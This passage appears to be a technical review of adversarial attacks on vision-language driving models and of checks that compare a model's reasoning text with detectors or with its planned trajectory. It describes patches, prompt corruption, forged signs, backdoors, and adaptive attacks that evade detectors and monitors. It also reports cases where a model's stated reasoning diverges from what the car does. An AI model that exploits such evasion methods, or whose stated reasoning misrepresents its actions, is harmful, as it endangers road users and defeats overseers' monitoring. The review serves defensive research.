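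The illustration shows one error but not how common such errors were, though the test scores offer a hint. CAD lowered the overall score of Dolphins on its own question set from 44.88 to 34.67. Scores fell most on questions about objects, from 30.24 to 16.67, a drop of 45%, compared with about 28% for weather and 14% for traffic. This is encouraging because a detector can check objects. But a lower score only means that the answers moved away from the reference answers, which can happen when an answer becomes vague without making any false claim.

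CAD's most striking result comes from a small test with physical vehicles. The abstract reports a 61.11% drop in route completion, which is a drop in percentage points, from 13 successful runs out of 18 to 2. The vehicles were two small research robots, a JetBot and a LIMO, on a track the researchers built. The patches were on a model stop sign and on another robot that blocked the route. In the published sequences, the JetBot passes the stop sign and the LIMO crashes into the other robot.

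In these runs Dolphins issued commands such as "Keep going straight", and a second language model turned them into wheel speeds and steering angles. Such a command names no object, so it makes no claim about the scene that a detector could check. The omission rule could still catch the crash if the detector reported a vehicle in the path while the command was to keep going.

Whether the model and the detector would disagree here depends on whether the detector recognises a vehicle with a patch stuck to it. In the bus-shelter scene, the patch was some distance from the pedestrian and the pixels showing him were unchanged, but here the attacker altered the appearance of the object the detector would have to find. Wang and colleagues don't report a detector's output for the patched vehicle, so their physical test doesn't show whether the check would have worked.

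Timing is a separate problem. In their simulator test, they attacked LMDrive's camera images every 50 frames, and its driving score fell from 49.29 to 39.99. If this means that only one frame in 50 carried the noise, a check that requires three contradictions in five frames would never raise an alarm, even with a perfect detector. LMDrive is a poor candidate for a check on words because it outputs control actions, but an attacker with access to the image data could use the same timing against a model that writes text.

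It is less clear whether ADvLM, a 2024 attack by Zhang and colleagues, would make the model and the detector disagree. The attack cut the answer score of DriveLM, a driving model that answers questions about road images, from 56.55 to 39.58. In a road test with noise added to the camera images in real time, a vehicle told to "go straight" left its route in 7 of 10 attacked trials and in none of the 10 clean ones. Only two of the seven deviations produced a warning and braking within half a second.

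The scores combine accuracy, closeness to reference answers and language quality. They don't separate an invented pedestrian from a wrong turn, so we can't tell from them whether a detector could have contradicted the text. Zhang and colleagues' attack damaged language quality less than an older method did, and they point out that a driver might take longer to notice an attack when the text still reads well. This favours comparison with a detector, which doesn't depend on the text sounding odd.

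### Corrupted instructions

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked Alpamayo through its text input and left the camera images unchanged. They added spelling noise, scrambled words and odd capitalisation, like the errors a faulty speech interface might produce. For a consistency check, this is the clearest case of an attack on the driving model alone, because a detector that sees only the images returns the same boxes with or without the attack.

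The two headline figures, 89% for reasoning and 72% for trajectories, come from different tests of Alpamayo 1. The first test used up to 100 corrupted prompts on each of 195 recorded scenes, and an attack succeeded if any of them shifted the reasoning text. In the second, the model drove through 50 simulated clips with one random corruption each time it was queried, and an attack succeeded if the car showed a sustained deviation beyond that of the clean run. The reasoning text shifted in 48% to 62% of these simulated clips, depending on which part was measured. Alpamayo 1.5 was more robust. Attacks shifted its reasoning in 42% to 63% of the recorded scenes and its trajectory in 48% of the simulated clips.

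An attack can change the text without making it false. A language model split each text into an object, its relation to the car, the risk it implied and the planned action, then compared these with the text from the clean run. Suppose the clean text says "Slow down for the lead vehicle" and the attacked text says "Slow down for the red light". If both the vehicle and the light are there, this counts as a successful attack, yet a detector would confirm both sentences. The object changed in 76.5% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 43.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, and an unknown share of those changes introduced an object that was absent. The 89% figure is for changes in the relation, such as the distance to a vehicle, which a detector's boxes can only partly check. The published rates therefore do not show how many of these attacks a detector could have exposed.

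The attack stopped Alpamayo 1 from writing any reasoning in 4.7% of recorded scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 8.8%. That leaves no text to compare with the detector's boxes, so an engineer would have to treat missing reasoning as a warning in itself. This is easy enough for a model that normally writes its reasoning.

Another defence against this attack takes less computation. Teymoorianfard and colleagues cleaned the instruction with fixed rules before it reached the model, correcting words against a small vocabulary, and this reduced the success rate for overall reasoning shifts from 83.6% to 42.8%. The method works because the corruption is visible in the input, but it would do nothing against a patch.

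### Forged signs and backdoors

A forged sign causes a disagreement only if the driving model repeats a false claim about objects. A placard with the text "Crossing clear, do not stop" could cause one, because the model might report a clear crossing while the detector finds a pedestrian on it. The text "Road closed, turn right" contains no claim that the detector can check, so a cautious attacker would choose that wording. A database of official sign locations would be more useful against it than a detector.

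The same test applies to backdoors. An attacker might train the model to write "the road is clear" whenever a certain object appears at the roadside. The check can compare that claim with the detector's output, and a detector trained on separate data is unlikely to have the same backdoor. But the attacker picks the training examples, and one who expects a consistency check would choose a backdoor that leaves the text accurate.

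### When the attack fools only the detector

Attacks on conventional vision networks are older than attacks on driving models that write text. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of model on the same tasks under three types of attack: shadows cast on traffic signs, patches that look like dirt on the road and mislead lane-keeping, and camouflage patterns on cars. None of these attacks was designed for vision-language models.

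The shadows cut the accuracy of YOLOv5-cls from 94.88% to 55.82% and that of ViT-small from 96.20% to 23.12%. Both networks are classifiers, so they correspond to the component that names a sign after a detector has located it. Camouflage cut the accuracy of the vehicle detector YOLOv5-dt from 97.01% to 62.27%. General vision-language models fine-tuned on the same tasks lost less than 8% on average across the attacks.

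When a camouflaged car fools only the detector, the driving model's text is right and the detector is wrong. The model writes "keep distance to the car ahead", the detector returns no box for that car, and the check records an undetected claim. If the check gives a missing box more weight for large, near objects because detectors rarely miss them, it will raise a strong alarm. The alarm is correct, since there is an attack. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the driving model was fooled and hand control to a system that relies on the detector, because that system would drive towards the car it has not found.

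The sign results allow a rough estimate of how often the two kinds of model would disagree. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracies of two models on the same pictures, and $D$ the share of pictures to which they give different labels. Whenever one is right and the other wrong, the labels differ, and they can only differ if at least one is wrong. Therefore

$$|a_1 - a_2| \;\le\; D \;\le\; (1-a_1) + (1-a_2)$$

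One of the fine-tuned models, NVILA-8B, was about 98% accurate on attacked signs and over 95% accurate on clean ones. It would disagree with ViT-small on at least about 75% of the shadowed signs and on fewer than 9% of the clean ones. It would disagree with YOLOv5-cls on at least 42% of the shadowed signs and on at most about 10% of the clean ones. A second fine-tuned model, Qwen-VL, was only about 83% accurate on attacked signs, which lowers the minimum disagreement to about 60% with ViT-small and 27% with YOLOv5-cls.

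These bounds apply to two models that each name a single sign. A driving model that writes a sentence about a whole scene is harder to compare with a detector, since it might not mention the sign at all. Still, these are about the closest published figures for a check in which the attack fools the detector but not the language model.

The check depends on fine-tuning. Without it, the six vision-language models in the study named only 1.19% to 31.24% of the traffic signs correctly, though they did much better at finding cars, scoring 60.64% to 92.06%. By the same formula, even the model that was best at naming signs would have disagreed with YOLOv5-cls on at least 63% of clean signs, too often for the check to be useful. A manufacturer therefore could not assume that a driving model trained mostly in one country could reliably check sign-reading in another.

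MohajerAnsari and colleagues also describe a possible setup in which a fine-tuned model runs in parallel with the car's existing perception system and the planner receives both outputs. The accuracies above were measured for each model separately. They support the idea that the second model would often be right when the first is wrong, but they don't show how well a combined system would perform or what a planner should do with two conflicting answers.

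The word "inherently" in the title is too strong if it suggests that vision-language models are hard to attack. Several of the same researchers worked on the CARLA study, in which patches made for driving models succeeded in about three-quarters of frames. The more likely explanation is that an attack works best on the kind of model it was made for. That is enough to support the argument for the consistency check, although how far attacks transfer between the two kinds of model is a separate question.

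### When the attack fools both

An attack can also cause different errors in the two models. A patch might make the driving model leave out a pedestrian and the detector report a truck where there is only a billboard. The check raises an alarm because "the road is clear" contradicts a truck in the path. The log would look the same if the truck were real and only the driving model had failed. Anyone who trusted the detector over the driving model would therefore brake for a truck that doesn't exist and still not know about the pedestrian.

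A consistency check can also miss errors when the driving model and the detector are wrong about different things. Suppose the driving model describes a red light as green and doesn't mention a cyclist in the next lane, while the detector, which has no labels for colours, misses the cyclist. The two outputs don't contradict each other, even though both are wrong.

When the driving model and the detector both miss the same pedestrian, the contradiction score is zero. To achieve this, an attacker only has to remove the one detector box that would contradict the driving model's text. The boxes for parked cars, signs and distant traffic can stay.

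## How well have consistency checks detected attacks in tests?

There appears to be no published test of this exact check on a driving model under attack, although a very recent one may exist. The available detection rates all come from checks that compare other things, such as detected objects with one another, or a caption with an image generated from it.

Many of these results are AUROC values, which here measure how reliably a check gives attacked images more suspicious scores than clean ones. Guessing gives 0.5. A check with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), one configuration had an AUROC of 0.947 but caught only 74.1% of attacks when it flagged 5% of clean images.

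### Does each object fit the scene?

The idea of detecting attacks by checking whether an object fits its surroundings goes back to *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's example, an attacker alters a stop sign so that a detector classifies it as a speed limit sign. The sign stands next to a zebra crossing, where speed limit signs are rare, so the label looks wrong even to someone who can't see the alteration.

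Their method, SCEME, attaches to Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. SCEME works in three steps:

1. It links each region to all the others and to the scene as a whole, and learns how much information each region should take from the rest.
2. It combines these links with the region's own visual features into a "context profile".
3. It passes the profile to an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Each class has its own auto-encoder, trained on clean images.

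If the detector labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, SCEME uses the auto-encoder for speed limit signs. That auto-encoder wasn't trained on profiles like the stop sign's, so it reconstructs the profile poorly, and SCEME flags an attack if the error is large enough.

Li and colleagues tested SCEME on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. The attacker knew everything about the detector and altered one object or patch of background at a time, to change a label, hide an object or make one appear. The alterations were either pixel noise or stickers added digitally rather than printed. AUROC exceeded 0.95 in 9 of the 12 combinations of photo collection, attack goal and type of alteration, and the lowest value was 0.869.

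They also tested 1,000 altered stop signs, all of which the detector misread, and reported how many SCEME caught at fixed false positive rates. This is the most useful result in the paper for an engineer:

| Clean regions flagged | Altered stop signs caught | Caught using visual features only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 52% |
| 1% | 74% | 64% |
| 5% | 89% | 83% |
| 10% | 93% | 91% |

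At the strictest setting, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 540, far better than any other result discussed here. But this figure is based on rates per region, and SCEME examines hundreds of regions per image. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per region would cause SCEME to flag about 26% of clean images with 300 regions each. Overlapping regions tend to produce the same error, so the real share is probably lower, though still well above 0.1%.

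It is also unclear how much of SCEME's success comes from context. A simpler baseline that used only statistics about which objects occur together had an AUROC of 0.546 to 0.810 for changed labels, while SCEME's visual features alone had 0.866 to 0.972 on the same attacks. These features carry some context, because each draws on a large part of the image. But they come from inside the detector, so a check that has only words and boxes cannot use them.

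*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses only the detector's output, not its internal features. The method divides the image into a three-by-three grid and turns each detection into a "word" that combines a class with a cell, such as "bus, centre". The words for one image form a sentence. A language model, SCENE-BERT, learns from correctly labelled images which words go together.

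To check a new image, the method hides one word at a time and asks SCENE-BERT to predict it from the rest. If $r_i$ is the confidence that SCENE-BERT gives to the word actually there, the score for the image is

$$c = \min_i r_i$$

so a single object that doesn't fit is enough to make the image suspicious. The method works with any object detector, and Yin and colleagues tried it with Faster R-CNN and YOLO. They generated up to 10,000 attacks of each type on each dataset and left out images with only one object, which have no context to check.

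The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 when the attack changed a label or added an object. When the attack hid an object, the AUROC was 0.74 on PASCAL VOC and only 0.55 on COCO, where detection was close to guessing. COCO images contain 7.7 objects on average, against 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, and a scene with many objects still looks normal after one disappears. City streets are more like COCO images, and the most serious error there is missing a pedestrian.

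Comparing the reasoning text with a separate detector's output should avoid this weakness. If the detector finds a pedestrian, that detection contradicts "the road is clear", even if an empty crossing would be plausible. This is a good reason to prefer checking the image again over judging what is plausible, but the comparison only works if the detector detects the pedestrian.

SCENE-BERT also misses swaps that fit the scene, such as a bus relabelled as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that these are less dangerous, since a driving model that mislabels a bus as a car is still unlikely to hit it. That seems right for buses but less convincing for traffic lights, because a swap between red and green also fits the scene and could cause a crash.

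In the main experiments of both studies, the attackers knew the detector but did not try to evade the check. An attacker could evade SCENE-BERT simply by choosing a false label that suits the scene.

Both methods protect an object detector, not a driving model. They could still be useful alongside a check on reasoning text, because a contradiction between the text and the detector's output doesn't show which is wrong. If SCEME also flagged the detector's box, that would be a reason to doubt the box.

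### Does the caption match the image?

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, come closer to the check on a driving model, since they test a vision-language model's words against the image. The model under test writes a caption. A separate image generator draws a new picture from that caption, and an image encoder converts the original and the new picture into lists of numbers, $z_{\text{in}}$ and $z_{\text{gen}}$. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

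$$S = \frac{z_{\text{in}} \cdot z_{\text{gen}}}{\lVert z_{\text{in}} \rVert \, \lVert z_{\text{gen}} \rVert}$$

The check flags the image if $S$ falls below a threshold. If an attack makes the model describe a photograph of a dog as a plate of fruit, the generator draws fruit, and the two pictures get a low score.

The scores of clean and attacked images overlap. With the captioning model UniDiffuser and one of the encoders, clean images averaged 0.720 and attacked ones 0.414, but some clean images scored as low as 0.241 and some attacked ones as high as 0.872. Fares and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. At that threshold, the check detected 91.7% of attacks and flagged 8.5% of clean images. For another model, Img2Prompt, with scores averaged over five encoders, the rates were 83.4% and 16.7%. A flag therefore multiplies the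 odds of an attack by about 11 in the first case and 5 in the second.

The checker must be independent of the attack. With a different encoder, the check on UniDiffuser caught 36.8% of attacks and flagged 63.6% of clean images, which is worse than guessing, probably because the attack had been built against that encoder. Fares and colleagues recognise this risk and address it by using several encoders.

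A randomised version picks the generator and the encoders at random for each image and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights. The table shows its detection accuracy for seven vision-language models from 2022 and 2023, across various settings and attacks. Half of the test images were attacked, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The other columns show the accuracy of three simpler methods that Fares and colleagues ran for comparison.

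| Model under attack | MirrorCheck, randomised | Caption scored against image | Answers of five models compared | Altered copies compared (JailGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 86–99% | 57–59% | 65–68% | 81–83% |
| BLIP | 89–97% | 55–61% | 64–66% | 79–84% |
| BLIP-2 | 79–99% | 58–62% | 65–70% | 80–89% |
| Img2Prompt | 81–92% | 55–56% | 60–61% | 81–83% |
| LLaVA | 73–85% | 52% | 62% | 85% |
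| OpenFlamingo | 74–81% | 51% | 60% | 87% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 62–67% | 51% | 57% | 85% |

The paper gives the overall range as 65% to 99%, although MiniGPT-4 falls slightly below it. The OpenFlamingo row matters most for driving because the driving model Dolphins is built on OpenFlamingo. A detector with 80% accuracy and equal error rates on clean and attacked images would wrongly flag one clean image in five.

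The third column shows the results of scoring the caption directly against the image with a model that matches pictures to text. This did little better than guessing. Fares and colleagues had avoided this approach because earlier work suggests that such models ignore word order and handle position and verbs badly. A driving check that relied on an open-vocabulary detector might have some of the same weakness, especially for claims like "the cyclist is on our left".

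The result of comparing five models is also worrying, because this is the simplest way to get a second opinion from other models. Part of the problem may be that two correct captions of the same picture can differ a good deal, so the models would disagree even on clean images. An object detector might have less of this problem because it uses a fixed list of labels. The attack may also have affected several of the models at once. The published scores don't separate these explanations, and researchers who use a method only as a baseline may not have tuned it carefully.

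Redrawing the image from its words would work poorly for a driving model. "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead" mentions one object, so the generator would have to invent the rest of the street, and even a correct sentence could get a low score. If the model left out a pedestrian 40 metres away, the score might barely change, because he occupies a small part of the picture and the score measures the overall resemblance of two images.

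The full process also takes about 15 seconds per image on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. Using fewer drawing steps cuts this to 1.2 seconds but slightly reduces detection. A car at 50 km/h travels about 17 metres in 1.2 seconds.

### When the attacker knows about the check

Fares and colleagues ran two tests with an adaptive attacker, and the results point in different directions. In both, the attacker looks for noise $\delta$ that produces the false caption and also keeps the similarity score high. In simplified notation, the attacker in the main test minimises

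$$L_{\text{caption}}(x+\delta) + \lambda\,(1-\bar{S})$$

where $L_{\text{caption}}$ is small when the model gives the desired false caption, $\bar{S}$ is the average similarity over all the encoders the check might use, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

The attacker has to calculate how each pixel affects the score, but the calculation can't pass through the caption because it consists of separate words. The researchers therefore trained a small network that converts the captioning model's internal signals directly into the form the image generator needs, so the attacker can calculate the noise without going through the words.

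In the main test, detection accuracy exceeded 98% in every setting with seven or more encoders, but the test used only ten pairs of images and target captions. A check that catches ten attacks out of ten could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 74%, because a check with that rate would still catch all ten about 5% of the time.

The other test, reported in the supplement, varied how many of the check's encoders the attacker knew. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary check and the second is for the version with noise in the encoders' weights.

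| Encoders used by the check | Attacker knows all | Attacker knows all but one | Attacker knows all but two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% / 50% | 90% / 90% | – |
| 2 | 60% / 70% | 70% / 80% | 90% / 90% |
| 3 | 65% / 75% | 65% / 75% | 80% / 80% |
| 4 | 65% / 75% | 65% / 80% | 85% / 85% |
| 5 | 75% / 85% | 75% / 90% | 85% / 80% |

With a single encoder, the check was 90% accurate when the attacker didn't know the encoder, but 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when the attacker did. The paper's claim that accuracy "remains high" even when the attacker knows every encoder is therefore generous. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 test images, so small differences between figures mean little.

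Evading the check made the model's caption less like the one the attacker wanted, with the similarity between them falling from 0.73 to between 0.60 and 0.67. How much this would protect a car depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who needs a precise sentence may fail, but an attacker who only wants the pedestrian left out could use many different sentences.

The single-encoder row is probably the closest comparison for a driving check, which would normally use one detector. If that detector is a public model, an attacker can account for it when computing the attack. A manufacturer could keep its detector private or choose between several at random. The table suggests both would help, but no one has tried either in this setting.

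### Does the model agree with itself?

A check can also compare a model's answers to two versions of the same image. It alters the original slightly, for example by filtering or cropping it, and repeats the question. Noise tuned to exact pixel values may stop working after a small change, whereas a real pedestrian remains visible. If the answers differ, the check flags the image.

Fares and colleagues adapted three methods of this kind, JailGuard, SmoothVLM and DPS, as baselines, which scored between 74% and 95%. All three did better than MirrorCheck on OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4 and matched its best result on LLaVA, so the paper's claim that MirrorCheck consistently outperforms other methods is true mainly for the captioning models. In this one comparison, asking a conversational model the same question several times was at least as good a defence as generating an image from its caption.

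Repeating a question on blurred, shifted or cropped images may work less well on the road, because a patch that keeps working as the car approaches should also work after a mild blur or shift. The model would then give the same wrong answer each time. Cropping can remove the patch, but it can also remove a pedestrian. Each repeated question also needs another pass through the driving model, which is the slowest component.

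Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoid repeated captions. Their detector uses a CLIP-style model, which scores how well an image matches a given phrase. They compare each image with a fixed set of general phrases in seven categories. From the scores they compute 43 numbers that describe the pattern:

- how strongly the image responds to each category
- whether related phrases get similar scores
- how far the responses lie from those of clean images
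- how much they change when the image is shifted, blurred or given a different contrast

A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, judges whether the pattern of responses to different phrases looks normal. The idea is that an attack may leave confidence in the top answer high but disturb the responses to many other phrases.

The tests used three versions of the CLIP-style model, five attacks, and three collections of small images of single objects (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet). When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, AUROC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995. When it was trained on one attack and tested on the other four, AUROC still ranged from 0.901 to 0.998. This is reassuring because a defender can't train on every attack in advance.

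The results were much worse when the attacker took the detector into account. Average AUROC over three attacks was 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10. When the attacker didn't know about the detector, the same attacks on a very similar model gave values of 0.98 or more. The new detector is still an improvement, since four older methods averaged between 0.648 and 0.752 against attackers who knew about them, but most of its high scores come from tests in which the attacker didn't know about it.

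This detector's main advantage for driving is speed. It takes about 30 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA A100, or 13 if it skips the altered copies, and would fit within a 100-millisecond planning cycle. However, it doesn't check the driving model's text, so it can warn that an image looks abnormal to a CLIP-style model but can't detect that the text leaves out a pedestrian. The warning also depends on the attack disturbing the CLIP-style model, and noise made for Alpamayo might affect that model only slightly.

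### The nearest test on driving images

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence on images made to attack driving models. Its detection stage, NutNet++, checks for tampering by dividing the image into blocks, rebuilding each block and measuring the error, on the assumption that altered blocks are harder to rebuild. It then uses both the size and the spread of the errors. Noise over the whole image produces errors everywhere, while a patch concentrates them in one place.

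To measure this, NutNet++ finds the largest connected group of blocks with high errors and calculates its share of the total error, $C_{\text{local}}$. It also calculates $\tilde{H}$, which is close to 1 when the error is spread evenly over the image. The two combine into

$$C_{\text{enh}} = C_{\text{local}}\,(1-\tilde{H})^{0.8}$$

In an invented example, one group of blocks accounts for half of an image's error and $\tilde{H}$ is 0.9. The result is about 0.079, above the alarm threshold of 0.03, so the system treats the image as patched. If the largest group has a fifth of the error and $\tilde{H}$ is 0.99, the result is 0.005, which is below the threshold. The system then raises an alarm only if the errors are large overall, in which case it assumes noise. It covers patches with grey, and for noise it may add corrective words to the question put to the driving model.

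The driving images came from the benchmark for CADA, the attack by Wang and colleagues that drove small robots off course. NutNet++ had an accuracy of 71.89%, an F1 of 73.94% and an AUROC of 0.799. These figures are modest, and the accuracy is hard to interpret. The benchmark has one clean level and four attack levels. If the levels are equally large, 80% of the images were attacked, and a detector that flagged every image would be right 80% of the time about whether there was an attack. The comparison isn't exact, because the published accuracy may also count a patch mistaken for noise as an error. Peng and colleagues acknowledge false detections and attribute them mainly to the weakest attacks, which look almost like clean images.

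NutNet++ appears to do better on two general collections. It recognised 85.75% of images with noise and 85.60% of those with patches as attacked. The patch images are useful evidence because they are photographs of real printed patches. But neither figure says anything about false alarms. If every test image is attacked and the detector catches a share $r$, precision is perfect and

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

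For $r = 0.856$ this gives 92.2%, almost exactly the published F1 of 92.25%, and the same holds for the noise images. Neither test seems to have included any clean images.

With the defence, Dolphins' overall score on clean scenes rose from 45.03 to 46.83, and its score on clean traffic signs rose from 55.57 to 56.07. The system is supposed to alter an image and its question only when it detects an attack, so the higher scores must come from false alarms or from variation between runs. Any false alarms in this test seem to have been harmless, perhaps because a grey square or a few extra words rarely matter, but a false alarm that made the car brake could be dangerous.

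The gains under attack were small. The abstract reports a 4.89% improvement, which is the sum of two separate averages, 1.06 points for noise and 3.83 points for patches. At the strongest noise level, the overall score rose by 0.88 points, but the score for detailed descriptions fell from 36.44 to 28.96 and the traffic light score fell from 59.03 to 54.77. A consistency check would use this kind of text, so running it after such a correction could leave it with worse descriptions to check than the attack alone would have produced.

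Peng and colleagues call CADA an adaptive attack, meaning that it is tailored to driving models. Its designers did not build it to evade NutVLM, and the paper reports no attack built for that purpose. The whole system processed 0.44 frames per second, compared with 0.46 without the correction to the question, so the defence added little delay to an already very slow driving model.

### From photographs to a moving car

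Most of these tests used unrelated still photographs, whereas a car's camera records the same scene many times. Combining results from several frames could improve detection, but the gain depends on how independent the check's errors are from frame to frame. Suppose a check flags 80% of attacked frames and 20% of clean ones, roughly MirrorCheck's rates for LLaVA. If the errors were independent, requiring three flags in five frames would catch 94% of attacks and raise a false alarm in about 6% of clean sequences. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a check that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the next four, and the improvement could be close to zero. None of these studies measured it.

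The type of attack matters just as much. The tests of MirrorCheck and the response-profile detector used noise or distortion spread over the whole image, which an attacker who can only put a printed poster on a bus shelter can't produce. The evidence on patches consists of SCEME's simulated stickers and NutVLM's results, and both checks examined the image's visual features without comparing the image with any text.

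The mix of test images also makes the results look better than they should. MirrorCheck was tested on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, while nearly every frame on a real road is clean. Fares and colleagues raised the share of clean images to 99.9% and report that performance improved. Better accuracy is very weak evidence here, because a check that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

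## If the words match the scene, is the driving safe?

The driving may still be unsafe. The consistency check tests only the reasoning text, but the car follows the trajectory, and in Alpamayo the two can differ. Suppose the text reads "Stop for the pedestrian", the detector reports a pedestrian, and the planned trajectory continues at 40 km/h. The text matches the detector's output, so the check raises no alarm.

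Even without an attack, a model can describe the scene accurately and still plan an unsafe trajectory. Annotators judged 17 of the 150 trajectories that Yu and colleagues collected from Alpamayo 1.5 to be unsafe, and 9 of those 17 came with a text that was accurate and recommended a safe manoeuvre. A perfect check of the text against the scene would therefore have missed more than half of the unsafe trajectories. Comparing the text with the trajectory would catch some of them.

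### How often the trajectory departs from the text

Yu and colleagues first judged the 150 texts without looking at the trajectories. They found 50 (33.3%) unreliable, meaning ungrounded, unsafe or incoherent. Of these, 43 were ungrounded, 7 recommended something unsafe and 6 were incoherent (six texts failed on two counts).

They then compared the 100 reliable texts with their trajectories. A trajectory was inconsistent if it contradicted the stated manoeuvre, left it out or departed from it substantially, for example by merely slowing down when the text called for a complete stop. This was true of 26 of the 100. A separate judgement of safety gave the following counts:

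| Trajectory | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with the text | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| Consistent with the text | 2 | 72 | 3% |

With so few cases, the true share of unsafe trajectories could plausibly be from about 14% to 46% in the first row and from 1% to 9% in the second. Those ranges don't overlap, so the link between inconsistency and danger is probably real, at least for scenes like these. One annotator labelled most of the pairs alone. A second independently labelled 10 pairs and agreed on consistency and safety every time.

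The study measured how often text and trajectory diverge in normal operation, and how often the divergence is dangerous. It used no attacks, so it doesn't show whether an attack would make them diverge. Most inconsistent trajectories were harmless, so even a perfect comparison of text and trajectory would have raised 19 alarms over safe plans while finding 7 unsafe ones.

The two unsafe trajectories in the second row did what the text described, so no such comparison could find them. Such cases may not be rare. Yu and colleagues also picked out 15 unsafe trajectories with reliable texts from hazardous or unusual scenes, and 5 of them were consistent with the text. A plan can also follow a sensible text too strongly. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) gives an example in which the text looks correct but the plan runs far ahead of the recorded drive.

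### Why a curve looks like a lane change

Reasoning text describes a manoeuvre relative to lanes and other road users. The positions in a trajectory are relative to where the car is now and the direction it is facing. On a bend of radius $R$, a car that keeps perfectly to its lane for a distance $s$ moves sideways from its original heading by roughly

$$y \approx \frac{s^2}{2R}$$

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 89 metres in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo trajectory. On a gentle bend with a radius of 600 metres, it ends up 6.6 metres to one side of its initial straight-line path, which is nearly two lane widths. A program that uses only the coordinates could easily misclassify this as a lane change and mark "keep lane" as false.

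Yu and colleagues tested three monitors, each of which gets more information than the one before:

1. The rule-based monitor turns the text and the trajectory into labels such as "stop" or "turn left" and compares the labels.
2. The ego-frame monitor gives a language model the text and a waypoint for every 0.8 seconds, with speeds and accelerations. This "judge" scores the consistency from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.
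3. The lane-aware monitor also gives the judge the trajectory's distance from the centre of the lane at each of those waypoints.

To find the correct lane, the third monitor takes every route that the map allows from the car's position and picks the one closest to the trajectory. This is the route $j$ with the smallest $\sum_k e_{k,j}^2$, where $e_{k,j}$ is the sideways distance of waypoint $k$ from route $j$. The trajectory that ended 6.58 metres to the right came with the text "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". Measured against the lane, it moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. That is a shift of 1.5 metres to the left, which matches the direction in the text.

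When the lane is chosen this way, a trajectory that takes the wrong branch at a fork stays close to the lane centre, because it is measured against the branch it took. The judge would have to detect the error from the route's change of heading, which the monitor also supplies.

Yu and colleagues ran the second and third monitors with four different judges. The ranges in the table cover all four:

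| Monitor | Inconsistent pairs caught (of 26) | Consistent pairs flagged (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Ego-frame | 18–22 | 15–28 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Lane-aware | 21–23 | 4–22 | 0.65–0.82 |

Lane information helped mainly by removing false alarms. It mattered more than the quality of the judge. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, had an F1 of 0.71 with lane information, while the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.61 without it. Part of the gain may come from the judge's instructions, which Yu and colleagues also rewrote for the lane-aware version.

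Some errors remained. One judge rejected a "stop" because the car was still creeping at a few centimetres per second. Judges also struggled with "keep distance to the lead vehicle" because the monitor gave them no data on that vehicle, so they had to guess from the car's own speed. An object detector that tracks the vehicle over several frames could supply the distance.

Speed is another obstacle. The rule-based monitor takes 2 milliseconds, but the language models that Yu and colleagues timed had median times of 3.75 to 30.5 seconds per pair when given lane information. A fourth judge, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. It took about 0.1 seconds, roughly the time between two plans, but it flagged 22 of the 74 consistent pairs.

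The lane problem also limits how far we can trust other measurements. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared texts that announced a move to the left or right with the side on which the trajectory ended. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than a coin toss. They used the raw end position without correcting for the shape of the lane, so some of the 84 mismatches may be nudges on a bend, like the one around the bin.

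The lane problem may not explain the whole result, though. Another VLA, AutoVLA, matched its text by the same measure in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and in 66 of 74 on the dataset used for Alpamayo. AutoVLA's texts may have included more full turns, which are large enough to show up in raw coordinates, or its trajectories may follow its text more closely.

Even a perfect comparison would test only the manoeuvre, not the reason for it. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) points out that the same motion can have different causes. A slowing trajectory fits both "slow down for the red light" and "slow down for the pedestrian", so the detector still has to check whether the light or the pedestrian exists.

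### Does the text steer the car?

Even when text and trajectory agree, the car may not be acting on the stated reason. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the CARLA simulator by replacing the models' texts with others and observing how the driving changed.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead cut the distance it travelled in 5.9 seconds by about 20 metres. The researchers then placed real obstacles on the road and kept inserting a claim that the road was clear and a recommendation to accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a stationary car that filled the lane. Without the inserted text, it stopped for every obstacle.

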